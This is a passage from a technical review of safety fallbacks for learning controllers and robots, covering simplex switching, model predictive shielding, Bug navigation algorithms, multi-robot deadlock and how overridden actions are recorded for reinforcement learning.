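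In *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) model a swerve in which the car steers along one circular arc and then an opposite one, which straightens it parallel to the road in the next lane. They leave room for the car's corners, which stick out as it turns, and assume that the car accelerates as hard as it can during the reaction delay. At higher speeds, a car that can swerve needs less following distance than one that can only brake. De Iaco and colleagues prove that no collision occurs if every vehicle keeps the following distance they derive, but the proof assumes that a lane or shoulder is free and that no vehicle brakes and swerves at the same time.

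The speed at which swerving becomes better than braking depends on the vehicle and the obstacle. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes an older calculation by Hattori, Ono and Hosoe, in which either pure braking or pure steering was acceptable up to 18.6 m/s (67 km/h), depending on the distance to the obstacle. The review adds that braking and steering can be combined above that speed, an option the older work did not cover.

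### Going round an unexpected obstacle

An agent can follow an obstacle's edge without having to learn how. Join and Fliess (2025), in *Avoidance of an unexpected obstacle without reinforcement learning*, use control theory to steer a simulated wheeled robot along a planned path. If the path crosses a danger zone (the obstacle's outline plus a safety margin), the robot takes the shorter way round and then continues along the original path.

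Join and Fliess tried two controllers. One uses the robot's equations of motion and corrects for disturbances estimated from recent measurements. The other does not use these equations and continually fits a very simple model to the robot's latest behaviour. The researchers multiplied the robot's sideways speed by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 to imitate something like a crosswind, and both controllers still followed the path closely. The second controller always passed on the right because its model cannot represent headings of 90 degrees or more. This made the detour longer, and the robot passed rather close to the obstacle.

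The method needs little computation and no training, which is a fair argument against learning a manoeuvre that a designer can write down. But the simulated robot had no momentum. Its controller sets speed and heading directly, so it has no stopping distance. For a vehicle with momentum, the designer would still need a test of whether it can complete the bypass from its current state. Join and Fliess also plot individual runs without reporting collision rates, and they did not run a reinforcement-learning agent for comparison.

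### The simplex switch

Control engineers developed such a test for controllers that perform well but are too complicated to verify. In the simplex architecture, the complicated controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches between it and a simple backup controller. For a learning agent, the task policy is the complicated controller and the detour is the backup.

The switch depends on the set $\mathcal{R}$ of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines $\mathcal{R}$ so that a machine that starts in it stays in it while the backup is in control. For a robot that brakes in front of a wall, $\mathcal{R}$ contains the states in which the wall is at least the stopping distance away.

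The task policy acts for a whole time step between checks, so a decision module that waited until the robot reached the edge of this set would sometimes switch too late. A common remedy is to shrink $\mathcal{R}$ by the furthest the state can move in one step, and to switch as soon as the robot leaves the smaller set. Suppose the robot is moving towards the wall at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² without delay, and checks every 0.1 s, and the task policy can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the robot covers 1.01 m during the next step and reaches 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.4 m to stop. The detour must therefore begin 11.4 m from the wall, although the robot could stop within 10 m if it braked immediately.

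For one family of backup controllers, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes $\mathcal{R}$ as an ellipsoid, $x^\top P x < 1$, where $x$ is the state and $P$ is a matrix the engineer computes in advance. The decision module then only has to check this inequality. The same paper notes that the original simplex design protects only against faults in the complicated controller. If the backup contains an error, the switch passes control to a faulty manoeuvre.

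According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), methods for deriving the switching rule trade computing time against caution. Some precompute algebraic conditions, and others work out a proof while the machine runs. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a system that checks each proposed sequence of commands at run time, so nobody has to verify the backup beforehand. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

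### Model predictive shielding

A run-time check also works for a learned task policy with a fixed detour. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, has the agent simulate the detour before every action. The method has three steps:

1. Predict the state that the task policy's proposed action would lead to.
2. Simulate the detour from that predicted state, for at most $N$ steps.
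3. Execute the proposed action only if the simulated detour reaches lasting safety without passing through an unsafe state. Otherwise, execute the detour's action now.

"Lasting safety" means a set of states in which the backup can keep the agent safe for ever, such as standing still away from any danger. In pseudocode, the check is:

```
allow(s, a):
    x ← model(s, a)
    repeat N times:
        if x is lastingly safe:   return yes
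        if x is unsafe:           return no
        x ← model(x, detour(x))
    return no
```

This check interrupts the agent less often than a rule that assumes the worst action, because it uses the action that the task policy proposes. When the robot from the simplex example is 11.2 m from the wall, the worst-case rule has already started the detour. The simulation allows the robot to coast for another step, since it would then be 10.2 m from the wall and need 10 m to stop. It rejects an acceleration of 2 m/s², because the robot would then be 10.19 m from the wall and need 10.4 m to stop.

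The simulation must be long enough for the detour to finish. Braking from 10 m/s takes 2 s, or 20 steps, so $N$ must be at least 21. With a smaller $N$, the check would reject coasting at 10 m/s even on an empty road. That would slow the robot down but not endanger it, because the check treats an unfinished detour as a failure.

Bastani proves by induction that the agent never enters an unsafe state. A state is recoverable if the detour, started there, passes the check. The agent begins in a recoverable state, and every step from a recoverable state leads to another. The check allows the task policy's action only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, the agent takes the detour's action. Since the current state is recoverable, the detour has a harmless path from there to lasting safety, and its action moves the agent one step along that path. The rest of the path still leads to lasting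 safety, so the next state is recoverable too.

Nothing in the argument depends on how the task policy works. It can be a neural network that nobody has verified, or one that has learned nothing yet. The proof does depend on three other assumptions:

- The model is correct. It must predict the machine's motion exactly, and the agent must know where the obstacles are.
- The start is safe. If the agent begins in a state from which the detour already fails, the check has no safe action to fall back on.
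- There is a resting state that stays safe. For a car this may be a standstill, and for a drone a hover.

The third assumption is harder to satisfy for a machine that falls over when it stops. Bastani's test case was a cart with a pole balanced on it, where the slightest push topples a pole that is standing still. The backup uses a feedback controller that corrects small tilts, and Bastani computes a region of positions and speeds from which this controller keeps the pole up. The calculation approximates the equations of motion, so the proof does not strictly hold in this example, although Bastani argues that the approximation is very accurate.

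The task policy had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole tilt by more than 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the pole stayed within this limit with or without the shield, but the cart travelled less far with it. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states were safe under the task policy alone, but all of them were safe with the shield. In a third version, the backup could balance the pole but could not first bring a moving cart to rest. This version was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because the agent could never leave the small region around a balanced standstill. Bastani trained the manoeuvre that brings the cart to rest, but the same proof applies to a predefined one, and Bastani suggests full braking as the obvious choice for a car.

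### When the dynamics are random

When random forces affect the motion, one simulation of the detour shows only one of many possible outcomes. A robot that stops 5 cm short of the wall in the simulation may hit it if its wheels slip.

Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate the detour many times with random disturbances. For each time step they draw a box around all the simulated states. The boxes form a tube, and the check allows the proposed action only if the whole tube avoids unsafe states and ends inside the region of lasting safety. For a system with $n$ state variables, each box contains at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the possible states, with confidence $1-\delta$, if the number of simulations $K$ satisfies

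$$K \ge \frac{n \ln\frac{2eK}{n} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With four state variables, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 600,000 simulations. Li and Bastani used 1,500 to estimate the boxes in their experiments. With that number, the formula guarantees only that each box contains 84 per cent of the possible states. They also computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They acknowledge that such shortcuts break the guarantee and that the method is still too slow for production systems.

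The results were better than the formula suggests. Li and Bastani tested a cart with a pole and two kinds of simulated vehicle among random obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each. The robust shield had a safety probability of 1.0 in all three. The ordinary shield, which ignores the randomness, was only slightly safer than the task policy alone, which was often unsafe. In the hardest task, a vehicle that steers like a car, the robust shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20 per cent. The backup in these tests planned its route to a standstill during the run, so the figures do not show how well a fixed manoeuvre would have done.

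Even with enough simulations, the guarantee covers one step at a time. If each step had an independent one in 100,000 chance of failure, a robot that acts ten times a second would have a 30 per cent chance of failing within an hour. Li and Bastani point out that no method can do better under their assumptions, because a large enough disturbance can occur at any step.

### When obstacles move

Standing still does not protect an agent from an obstacle moving towards it. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*. Before the arm learned any task, they used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy that dodges obstacles, and then kept it fixed. At every step, the system simulates the task policy's action followed by a backup trajectory. If a collision occurs in the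 simulation, the system executes the backup policy's action instead. They compared this with an earlier method whose backup trajectories brake the arm to a halt.

The task policy in this comparison moved the arm at random. The table gives the average time until a collision. The evasive backup used a 2 s simulation.

| Surroundings | No detour | Braking | Evasive movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects on fixed orbits | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | over 2,000 s |
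| Balls thrown from random directions | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 160.3 s |
| A person reaching for random points | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 72.3 s |

Braking reliably prevented the arm from hitting itself or the table, and moving obstacles caused every remaining collision. The evasive backup also intervened less often, on 4.5 to 7.5 per cent of steps compared with 7.1 to 9.7 per cent for braking. The evidence against braking is strong in this setting, but stopping is a worse choice for this arm, which had a fixed base, than for a vehicle that can stop out of the way.

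Kiemel and colleagues identify three causes of the remaining collisions: the arm may start in an unsafe state, the simulation may be too short, or the obstacles may not move as predicted. With the orbiting objects, lengthening the simulation from 0.1 s to 0.5 s raised the average time to a collision from 6.8 s to 170 s. A short simulation is dangerous because the check detects only collisions within the simulated period and, unlike Bastani's check, does not require the backup to reach lasting safety.

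The predictability of the obstacles mattered even more. When the person reached for random points, the robot arm collided after 72 s on average. When Kiemel and colleagues made the person's movements predictable, the average rose above 2,000 s with the same backup and the same length of simulation. With thrown balls, no state is permanently safe, because the next ball can come from anywhere. The inductive proof therefore doesn't apply, and even the backup policy on its own collided after 85 s on average.

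If several futures are possible, the system can use a learned estimate of risk instead of a single simulation. Kiemel and colleagues trained a network to make this estimate, using data from past runs of the backup. The network also made the check fast enough to use. Simulating 2 s of backup movement at each step took more than twice as long as real time, while the network took less than a fifth of real time. With the network's estimate used to trigger the backup, the arm learned to throw balls into moving hoops. After training, it went more than 20,000 s without a collision among the orbiting objects and near the person, but only 86 s among the thrown balls.

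A lower risk threshold made the arm safer but slower. In a task where the arm had to reach target points among thrown balls, Kiemel and colleagues chose thresholds at which the backup replaced 15 or 30 per cent of the untrained policy's actions. After training, the stricter 30 per cent setting raised the average time to a collision from 69 to 89 s but reduced the number of targets reached per second from 0.70 to 0.52. They also ran a trained policy on a real arm, assuming that the two orbiting objects moved exactly as in training. This test showed that the movements were smooth enough and the computation fast enough for a real machine, but it did not include obstacles that move unpredictably.

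### When the model is unknown

An agent that lacks a model of its own motion can learn one while it acts, but the model may be wrong where the agent has little experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) therefore uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty with every prediction. The uncertainty is large where there is little data.

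The shield predicts the state after the proposed action and then the states that the detour would pass through. Each prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states,

$$\mathcal{E}(t) = \{x : (x-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (x-\mu_t) \le z^2\},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the most likely state, $\Sigma_t$ describes the uncertainty, and $z$ sets how much of that uncertainty the ellipsoid covers. The agent may take the proposed action if every ellipsoid avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the region of lasting safety. Early in training the ellipsoids are large, so the shield rejects most actions away from familiar states. They shrink as the agent collects data.

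Computing the ellipsoids directly is much faster than sampling. With sampling, an agent would need about 46,000 simulated runs without a failure at every check to show with 99 per cent confidence that a detour fails less than once in 10,000 times. In Goodall's timings for a 20-step detour, the direct method took 1.7 s, while sampling took 35.6 s with only 5,000 runs. Both are much too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second.

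The probabilities of failure add up over an episode. A tolerance of one in 10,000 per step guarantees at least a 0.90 probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps. The per-step figure is also a little optimistic. Goodall takes $z$ from the normal distribution for a single variable, but with four variables an ellipsoid of that size contains about 99.4 per cent of the likely states instead of 99.99. The chance of crossing any one straight boundary is still within the tolerance.

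Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training, its safety probability was 1.0 in all ten. The table compares its returns in five of the tasks with those of Bastani's shield and PPO-Lag. Bastani's shield had the exact model and no random disturbances. PPO-Lag is a standard method that penalises violations and adjusts the penalty during training.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Bastani's shield | PPO-Lag | Safety probability of PPO-Lag |
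|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart with a balanced pole | 30.7 | 43.2 | 171.0 | 0.81 |
| Drive out of a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | 73.2 | 0.88 |
| Go round an obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 34.2 | 0.00 |
| Drive under a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.00 |
| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 | 0.00 |

In the obstacle task, the backup is a simple braking manoeuvre. PPO-Lag achieved a higher return there by breaking the safety limits in every run. The shield lowers the return most clearly in the cart task, where the return was less than a fifth of PPO-Lag's.

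The agent violated the safety limits early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data, which is a serious weakness for a method meant to make learning safe on a real machine. The designer must also supply the backup and its region of lasting safety in advance. Goodall derived both from the equations of the simulated machines, so the experiments do not show how to obtain them for a machine that nobody has modelled.

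Another assumption is that the predicted states follow a normal distribution. Goodall found that this mostly held, but in the obstacle tasks the predictions failed the normality test at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. With 5,000 samples the test can detect small deviations, and Goodall suggests that the approximate sampling may partly explain the failures. The shield still prevented every violation at the end of training, so the error was probably small in these tasks.

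The hopping robot shows how much the shield depends on its backup. The robot's region of lasting safety was tiny compared with the range of positions in a normal hop, and the shield intervened on every step. The robot earned one point per step for staying upright but never hopped. Goodall concludes that such machines need backups, possibly learned, that work over larger regions. The shield can also handle moving obstacles if the designer knows how they move, but Goodall leaves unknown motion as an open problem.

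## When does the agent return to its task, and why can it get stuck?

A detour can be safe at every step and still keep the agent from finishing its task. Suppose the corridor robot's detour is "step back" instead of the route round the pit. In cell 5 the task policy proposes "right", the trigger fires, and the robot steps back to cell 4. Moving right is harmless there, so control returns to the task policy, which moves the robot to cell 5 again. The robot avoids the pit but never reaches the charging station, much like shielded agents that are repeatedly pushed back from a gate they have to pass. After 104 moves it has earned as little reward as a robot that drove straight into the pit.

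The loop never ends if the world is deterministic and the task policy, the trigger and the detour depend only on the current state, because an agent that returns to an earlier state must then repeat everything that followed. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) likewise concludes that deterministic navigation rules that react only to current sensor readings cannot, in general, guarantee arrival. To escape the loop, the agent needs memory, randomness, or a task policy that learns.

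### Return rules and what they cost

The table shows what five return rules do in the corridor. The task policy moves the robot down if it is in the upper row and right otherwise. If the task policy has not regained control by the end of the detour round the pit, the detour parks the robot in cell 8.

| Control returns when | Detour "step back" | Detour "up, right, right, down" |
|---|---|---|
| the trigger no longer fires | loops between cells 5 and 4 | loops between lower and upper cell 5 |
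| the pit is at least three moves away | loops between cells 5 and 3 | parks in cell 8 for ever |
| the detour has lasted four moves | loops between cells 5 and 1 | arrives |
| a simulation of the next ten moves sets off no trigger | waits in cell 1 for ever | arrives |
| the robot is closer to the station than when the detour began | waits in cell 1 for ever | arrives |

No return rule can fix "step back", because that manoeuvre never gets the robot past the pit. A robot that remembers its past attempts can try another detour from its list if the trigger fires a second time in cell 5. This requires somebody to supply the list and the robot to recognise that it has been in that cell before.

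The second and fourth rules are stricter than the trigger, so in some states a detour already under way would continue but a new one would not start. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. In the original simplex architecture, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the other controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a return rule and tried both versions, one simulating the task policy and the other using a safety margin. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), control likewise returns only once the machine is safe and stable.

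Phan and colleagues used the margin for a simulated rover. Its detour brakes to a halt, turns to a random safe heading and drives that way. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, the trigger fires if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. Control returns only when every obstacle is at least

$$5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 \text{ m}$$

away. The terms are five time steps at top speed, the longest braking distance, a fixed safety distance, and an allowance for blind spots between sensors. This guarantees that the trigger stays silent for the next four steps.

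The margin can prolong a detour in tight places. The rover is 0.2 m across, so it needs 1.82 m of free width before the task policy can take over again. It could drive down the middle of a passage 1.2 m wide at full speed, but a detour that began there would last until the rover had wandered out. Choosing headings at random also makes detours slow. The detour ran in 456 of 10,000 runs and averaged about 156 steps in each, whereas the task policy alone averaged 139 steps per run. The return rule does not affect safety, because the trigger keeps checking afterwards. Phan and colleagues found that the exact size of the margin mattered little.

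Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measured the same trade-off for a robot whose fallback is a supervisor instead of a fixed manoeuvre. If each handover costs $L$ time units, then $C$ handovers and $D$ supervised actions cost

$$B = L\,C + D.$$

If each handover counts as $L$ actions, ten interventions of two actions each total $20L + 20$, because every intervention needs a handover at both ends. Two interventions of ten actions each total only $4L + 20$. The robot hands control to the supervisor when it predicts that their actions would differ by more than a set threshold. It takes control back only when the actual difference falls below a second, lower threshold. In three simulated movement tasks, this method needed 60 per cent fewer handovers than an earlier one with a single threshold. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, it needed more supervisor actions, as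 expected with longer interventions. The method also adds noise to the supervisor's actions, so the two thresholds may not explain the whole reduction in handovers.

A minimum detour length prevents rapid switching more directly, but it can keep the wrong controller active. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) switched between two learned controllers on a real cart with a pole, one to swing the pole up and the other to balance it. They warn that careless switching makes the machine chatter, which wears out the motor and can destabilise the pole. They therefore widened the bounds within which the balancing controller stays active, so that it runs for longer each time without a fixed minimum. A fixed minimum would have kept that controller active even after a hard push had moved the pole beyond the range it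 could balance.

### How Bug algorithms guarantee arrival

The fifth rule in the table, which requires progress, comes from the Bug algorithms, a family of navigation rules dating from the 1980s. A Bug robot has its target's location but no map. It drives straight at the target, follows the edge of any obstacle it meets, and leaves the edge when a leave condition holds. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) describes how leave conditions developed.

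The simplest algorithm, Com, leaves the obstacle's edge as soon as the way towards the target is free. *Swarm Bug Algorithms for Path Generation in Unknown Environments* (2023) notes that it can loop for ever. This can happen in a room whose back wall stands between the robot and the target. The robot follows the back wall to the corner and starts along the side wall, away from the target. The way towards the target is now free, so the robot leaves the side wall and drives into the back wall again. A later version, Com1, leaves the edge only if the robot is closer to the target than when it hit the obstacle. On the side wall the robot is further away, so it keeps following the wall until it finds the door.

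Bug1 is slower but easier to prove correct. The robot follows the whole edge of the obstacle, notes the point closest to the target, goes back to that point and leaves from there. If the obstacle blocks the way even from the closest point, the target is unreachable. Otherwise the robot's next move brings it closer to the target than any point of that obstacle. Later obstacles can only bring the leave points closer still, so the robot never has to go round the same obstacle twice. With finitely many obstacles it must arrive. If $d$ is the straight-line distance to the target and $p_i$ the perimeter of obstacle $i$, the path is no longer than

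$$d + 1.5 \sum_i p_i,$$

which allows one full circuit of each obstacle and at most half a circuit back to the leave point. LaValle (2020) adds that the robot must remember which way back is shorter, or the factor rises to 2.

The guarantee can require a long detour. A robot 20 m from its target may travel 320 m if a wall with a perimeter of 200 m stands in the way, even if the gap is two steps to its left. *Multidimensional Online Robot Motion* (2009) describes a remedy called CBUG, in which the robot treats an ellipse around the start and the target as a wall. If it finds no route inside, it tries again with a larger ellipse. In Bug2, the robot avoids the full circuit by leaving the obstacle where its edge crosses the line from start to target, if this point is closer to the target than the point where the robot hit the obstacle.

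McGuire and colleagues tested five of these algorithms in 200 randomly generated buildings, each 14 m square, with a limit of 300 s. Com reached the target in about 60 per cent of the buildings. The four algorithms that require progress, including Com1 and Bug2, reached it in about 90 per cent. Their paths were roughly 2.5 to 3.3 times as long as those of a planner with a complete map.

These figures assume that the robot knows its exact position. When McGuire and colleagues added errors to the measured speed, so that the estimated position drifted, all the algorithms got worse. Com did best at all but the smallest error, because it stores no positions or distances that could be wrong. Com1 also got worse when the measured distance to the target contained errors. With a standard deviation of 6 m, its success rate fell to about 60 per cent, the same as Com's. A designer who adds a memory or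 a progress test therefore has to consider how well the robot can measure progress.

The proof requires the robot to head straight for the target between obstacles, but a learned task policy may move the agent away from the target again, undo the detour's progress, and bring it back to the same obstacle.

### Why moving obstacles break the guarantee

Bug1's proof also assumes that obstacles don't move. If they move, the closest point on the edge may no longer be the closest when the robot gets back to it, and an obstacle that the robot has passed can block it again.

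A robot can be faster than the obstacles and still make no progress. Matveev, Hoy and Savkin (2014), in *Reactive Kinematic Navigation among Moving and Deforming Obstacles with Global Proofs*, give an example with staggered walls that drift towards the robot. Suppose the walls are 1 m apart and move at 0.5 m/s, and the robot moves at 2 m/s but has to go 6 m sideways to get round each wall. This takes at least 3 s, during which the walls carry the robot back 1.5 m, and it gains only 1 m by passing. If each wall returns to the front of the queue once the robot is past, the robot moves backwards forever without a collision.

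Matveev and colleagues prove that a simple rule does make progress if the obstacles are convex, do not collide with one another, move more slowly than the robot, and leave enough space between them. The robot heads in the desired direction if it is free. Otherwise it aims to one side of the obstacle, and at close range it must leave an angle of more than

$$\arcsin\frac{v_{\text{obstacle}}}{v_{\text{robot}}}$$

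between its heading and the visible edge. For a robot twice as fast as the obstacles the angle is 30 degrees, and for one four times as fast about 14. The space that the proof requires shrinks as the robot's speed advantage grows. The rule needs no prediction of how the obstacles will move. However, the proof treats the robot as a point that can change its velocity at once, so a heavy vehicle would need a larger margin.

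### When two robots meet

Other robots are harder to handle than drifting walls because they react. If robots A and B meet head-on in the corridor with the pit removed, each has the same detour, "change rows".

```
          step 0          step 1          step 2
upper   .  .   .  .     .  A→  ←B  .    .  .   .  .
lower   .  A→  ←B  .    .  .   .   .    .  A→  ←B  .
```

Both agents move to the upper row, block each other there, and move back. Robots that stop instead of sidestepping get stuck too. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses two robots that each move as close to their goal as they can while keeping a minimum distance from each other. They come to rest exactly that far apart, in line with their goals, and neither can be stuck unless the other is too.

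Random choices can break the symmetry. If each robot picks a row at random, they choose different rows half the time, so they need two attempts on average, and the probability that they are still blocked after ten is about one in a thousand. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) gives a geometric reason why random nudges work in open space. The positions in which two robots are stuck form a set with zero volume, so a randomly chosen position has zero probability of being one of them.

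A robot that meets a person can instead let a small preference for left or right grow. In *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022), this preference has a growth rate of $-d + \alpha u$ near the undecided state, where $d$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $u$ is an attention level that rises as the person approaches. Any preference fades while $u$ is below $d/\alpha$, but once $u$ exceeds that level, even a tiny preference grows until the robot commits to a side.

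The right-hand rule needs neither chance nor communication. Each robot moves to its own right, which puts A in the lower row and B in the upper one. The cost is a longer path, because the rule pushes robots off their preferred routes even where a smaller change would do, as *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) points out. That paper changes the robots' speeds instead, and *LIVEPOINT* (2025) does the same when the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity is close to zero. If two robots of length $l$ are both a distance $d$ from the point where their paths cross, the first must cover $d + l$ while the second covers $d$, so it has to be faster by a factor of

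$$1 + \frac{l}{d}.$$

If two robots are each half a metre long and 2 m from a crossing, the first has to travel 25 per cent faster than the second to clear the crossing before the second reaches it. If they are instead 2 m outside opposite ends of a single-lane corridor 20 m long, the first would have to cover 22.5 m while the second covers 2 m, so in practice the second has to wait.

Under fixed priorities, the lower-ranked robot gives way, which works if it has somewhere to go. In a single-lane corridor, it may have to reverse all the way out, and if a third robot has followed it in, that robot must reverse too. The right-hand rule fails there because there is no room on the right.

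*Decentralized Multi-Robot Relative Navigation in Unknown, Structurally Constrained Environments under Limited Communication* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that the right-hand rule and fixed priorities often fail in narrow corridors or cause a cascade of new conflicts. This claim comes from its review of earlier work, and the paper did not test either rule. When no choice of speed would avoid a conflict, the paper's own robots look for an "escape point". Each robot samples points ahead and behind, scores them for progress, safety and smoothness, and drives towards the best one until the way is clear.

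In three simulated maps with narrow corridors and dead ends, eight robots had to cross from one side to the other. The full system succeeded every time, but without escape points the success rates were 25, 12.5 and 87.5 per cent. These rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests few trials, but the drop is large. It shows that these robots needed some local detour, but not that a sampled detour works better than one set by a simple rule.

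### A library of ready-made detours

*DDM* (Han and Yu, 2019) works out in advance how warehouse robots should get past one another. Each robot first plans a shortest path across a grid as if it were alone. If two robots would collide on the next step, the program finds an obstacle-free block of 3×3 cells that contains both. It gives every robot in the block a temporary goal, preferably the furthest point on its own path inside the block. It then looks up the quickest collision-free moves in a table, which is in effect a library of predefined detours. The robots return to their task when they reach their temporary goals.

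Up to nine robots in nine cells give about $3 \times 10^{11}$ combinations of start and finish. Numbering the robots by their starting cells removes the duplicates and leaves

$$\sum_{n=1}^{9} \binom{9}{n}^2 n! \approx 1.76 \times 10^7.$$

Rotating, mirroring and reversing a solution yields up to 16 table entries from one calculation, so the computer had to solve only about 1.1 million problems, which took six hours. The table is 500 MB on disk, and a thousand lookups take less than a millisecond.

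On an empty grid of 24 by 18 cells, the fastest version of DDM ran about 10,000 times faster than an exact solver and 60 times faster than ECBS, a planner that accepts slightly longer solutions. Most versions needed less than twice the shortest possible time to get all the robots to their goals. In a warehouse layout with up to 300 robots, DDM was more than 50 times faster than the other methods. A smaller table for blocks of 2×3 cells, under 300 KB, gave better solutions than the 3×3 table. Han and Yu had expected the opposite. They explain that a smaller block interrupts fewer other robots.

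DDM solved every problem it was tested on, but the paper gives no proof that it always will. If another robot has already claimed the preferred temporary goal, the program picks a random free cell, which may take the robot farther from its final goal. The method also requires every passage to be at least two or three cells wide, depending on the table, so it cannot be used in the narrow corridors where simple rules fail.

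In *Resolving Spatial-Time Conflicts*, Yakovlev and Andreychuk (2016) require each detour to make progress on resolving conflicts. Their simulated drones fly at constant speed and cannot stop in the air. To resolve a conflict, the program replaces two segments of one drone's path with two others that rejoin the original route. It accepts the detour only if it removes all conflicts with the paths already settled or postpones the next one to a later segment. Otherwise the drone takes off later. With 100 drones on city maps of 501 by 501 cells, removing the conflicts raised the path cost by less than 10 per cent. Yakovlev and Andreychuk have no proof that the method is correct.

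The methods of Han and Yu, Mao and colleagues, and Yakovlev and Andreychuk use planning rather than learning. Li, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Reciprocal Collision Avoidance for General Nonlinear Agents using Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy for two agents at a time, then restrict its actions with ORCA, a set of limits on each agent's velocity that prevents collisions. They note that ORCA can lead to deadlock if the agents' preferred velocities are badly chosen. A library like DDM's could in principle serve learning agents as well, but its trigger and temporary goals depend on knowing each robot's intended path. A learned task policy supplies only the next action, so the program would first have to simulate the policy to find out where the robot is going.

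## What does the agent learn when detours override its actions?

During training, the agent improves its task policy using a record of past steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a detour overrides the agent's action, the record becomes ambiguous, because the agent proposed one action and executed another. The designer's choice of what to store for that step affects whether the agent learns to avoid the danger by itself or keeps needing the detour.

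### Three ways to record an intervention

In cell 5 of the corridor, the task policy selects "right", which leads into the pit, but the detour moves the robot up instead. That move gives a reward of −1, and the robot needs six more moves to reach the charging station. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning, which shifts its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, with $\gamma = 1$ and every estimate starting at 0. The table shows the final estimates for cell 5.

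| The record holds | Value of "right" | Value of "up" | If the designer removes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right", reward −1 | −7 | −7 | the robot may step into the pit |
| "up", reward −1 | 0 | −7 | the robot steps into the pit |
| "up", reward −1, and "right", reward −11 | −17 | −7 | the robot goes round |

With the first record, the robot attributes the detour's result to the step it proposed. It learns that "right" leads safely to the upper row, so it values the two actions equally. If its own way around the pit were longer than the detour, it would prefer the step into the pit, because that triggers the detour.

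The second record is accurate but contains nothing about "right", which keeps its starting value of 0. This is the highest value in the cell, so the robot proposes the fatal step on every visit. The error also spreads backwards, so cell 4 now looks as good as cell 9, which is next to the station. A neural network has no untouched table entries, but it would estimate "right" in cell 5 from similar states, such as cells 1 to 4, where "right" is the best move.

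The third record adds an entry for the proposed step, with a penalty of 10. The robot learns that the step is bad without ever falling. The penalty $p$ is large enough if

$$p > G_{\text{detour}} - G_{\text{own}},$$

where $G_{\text{detour}}$ is the return when the detour steps in and $G_{\text{own}}$ is the best return the agent can get without it. Both are −7 here, so any positive penalty works. If the robot's own route were five moves longer, the penalty would have to exceed 5. False alarms are the drawback, because the agent then also learns to avoid harmless actions.

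Designers have not settled on what to record for learning when a safety method overrides the agent's action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveyed methods with hard safety guarantees. Of the 13 general-purpose methods that override actions during training and for which the survey lists what is stored, six store the proposed action with a penalty, five store it without one, and two store only the executed action.

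Krasowski and colleagues also benchmarked safety methods with five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All the methods kept the machines safe, and adding a penalty improved training. Replacing unsafe actions did best on average, ahead of shifting them to the nearest safe action or offering the agent only safe actions. This is encouraging for predefined detours, which are one kind of replacement (another draws a safe action at random). But both tasks consist of keeping a machine steady, so a manoeuvre that restores safety probably also helps with the task. A robot that has to get past a pit may gain less from detours.

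### On-policy and off-policy learning

Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC) can learn from actions that another policy chose, so the detour's "up" is valid training data for them. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions.

A small calculation shows what happens if that assumption is false. Policy-gradient methods, PPO among them, adjust a parameter $\theta$ in proportion to $G \cdot \partial \log \pi(a \mid s) / \partial \theta$. Suppose the robot in cell 5 proposes "up" with probability 0.1 and "right" with probability 0.9, and $\theta$ is the log-odds of "up". The derivative is 0.9 for "up" and −0.1 for "right". The return is −7 in both cases, because the detour turns "right" into "up". If the record holds the proposed action, the average adjustment is

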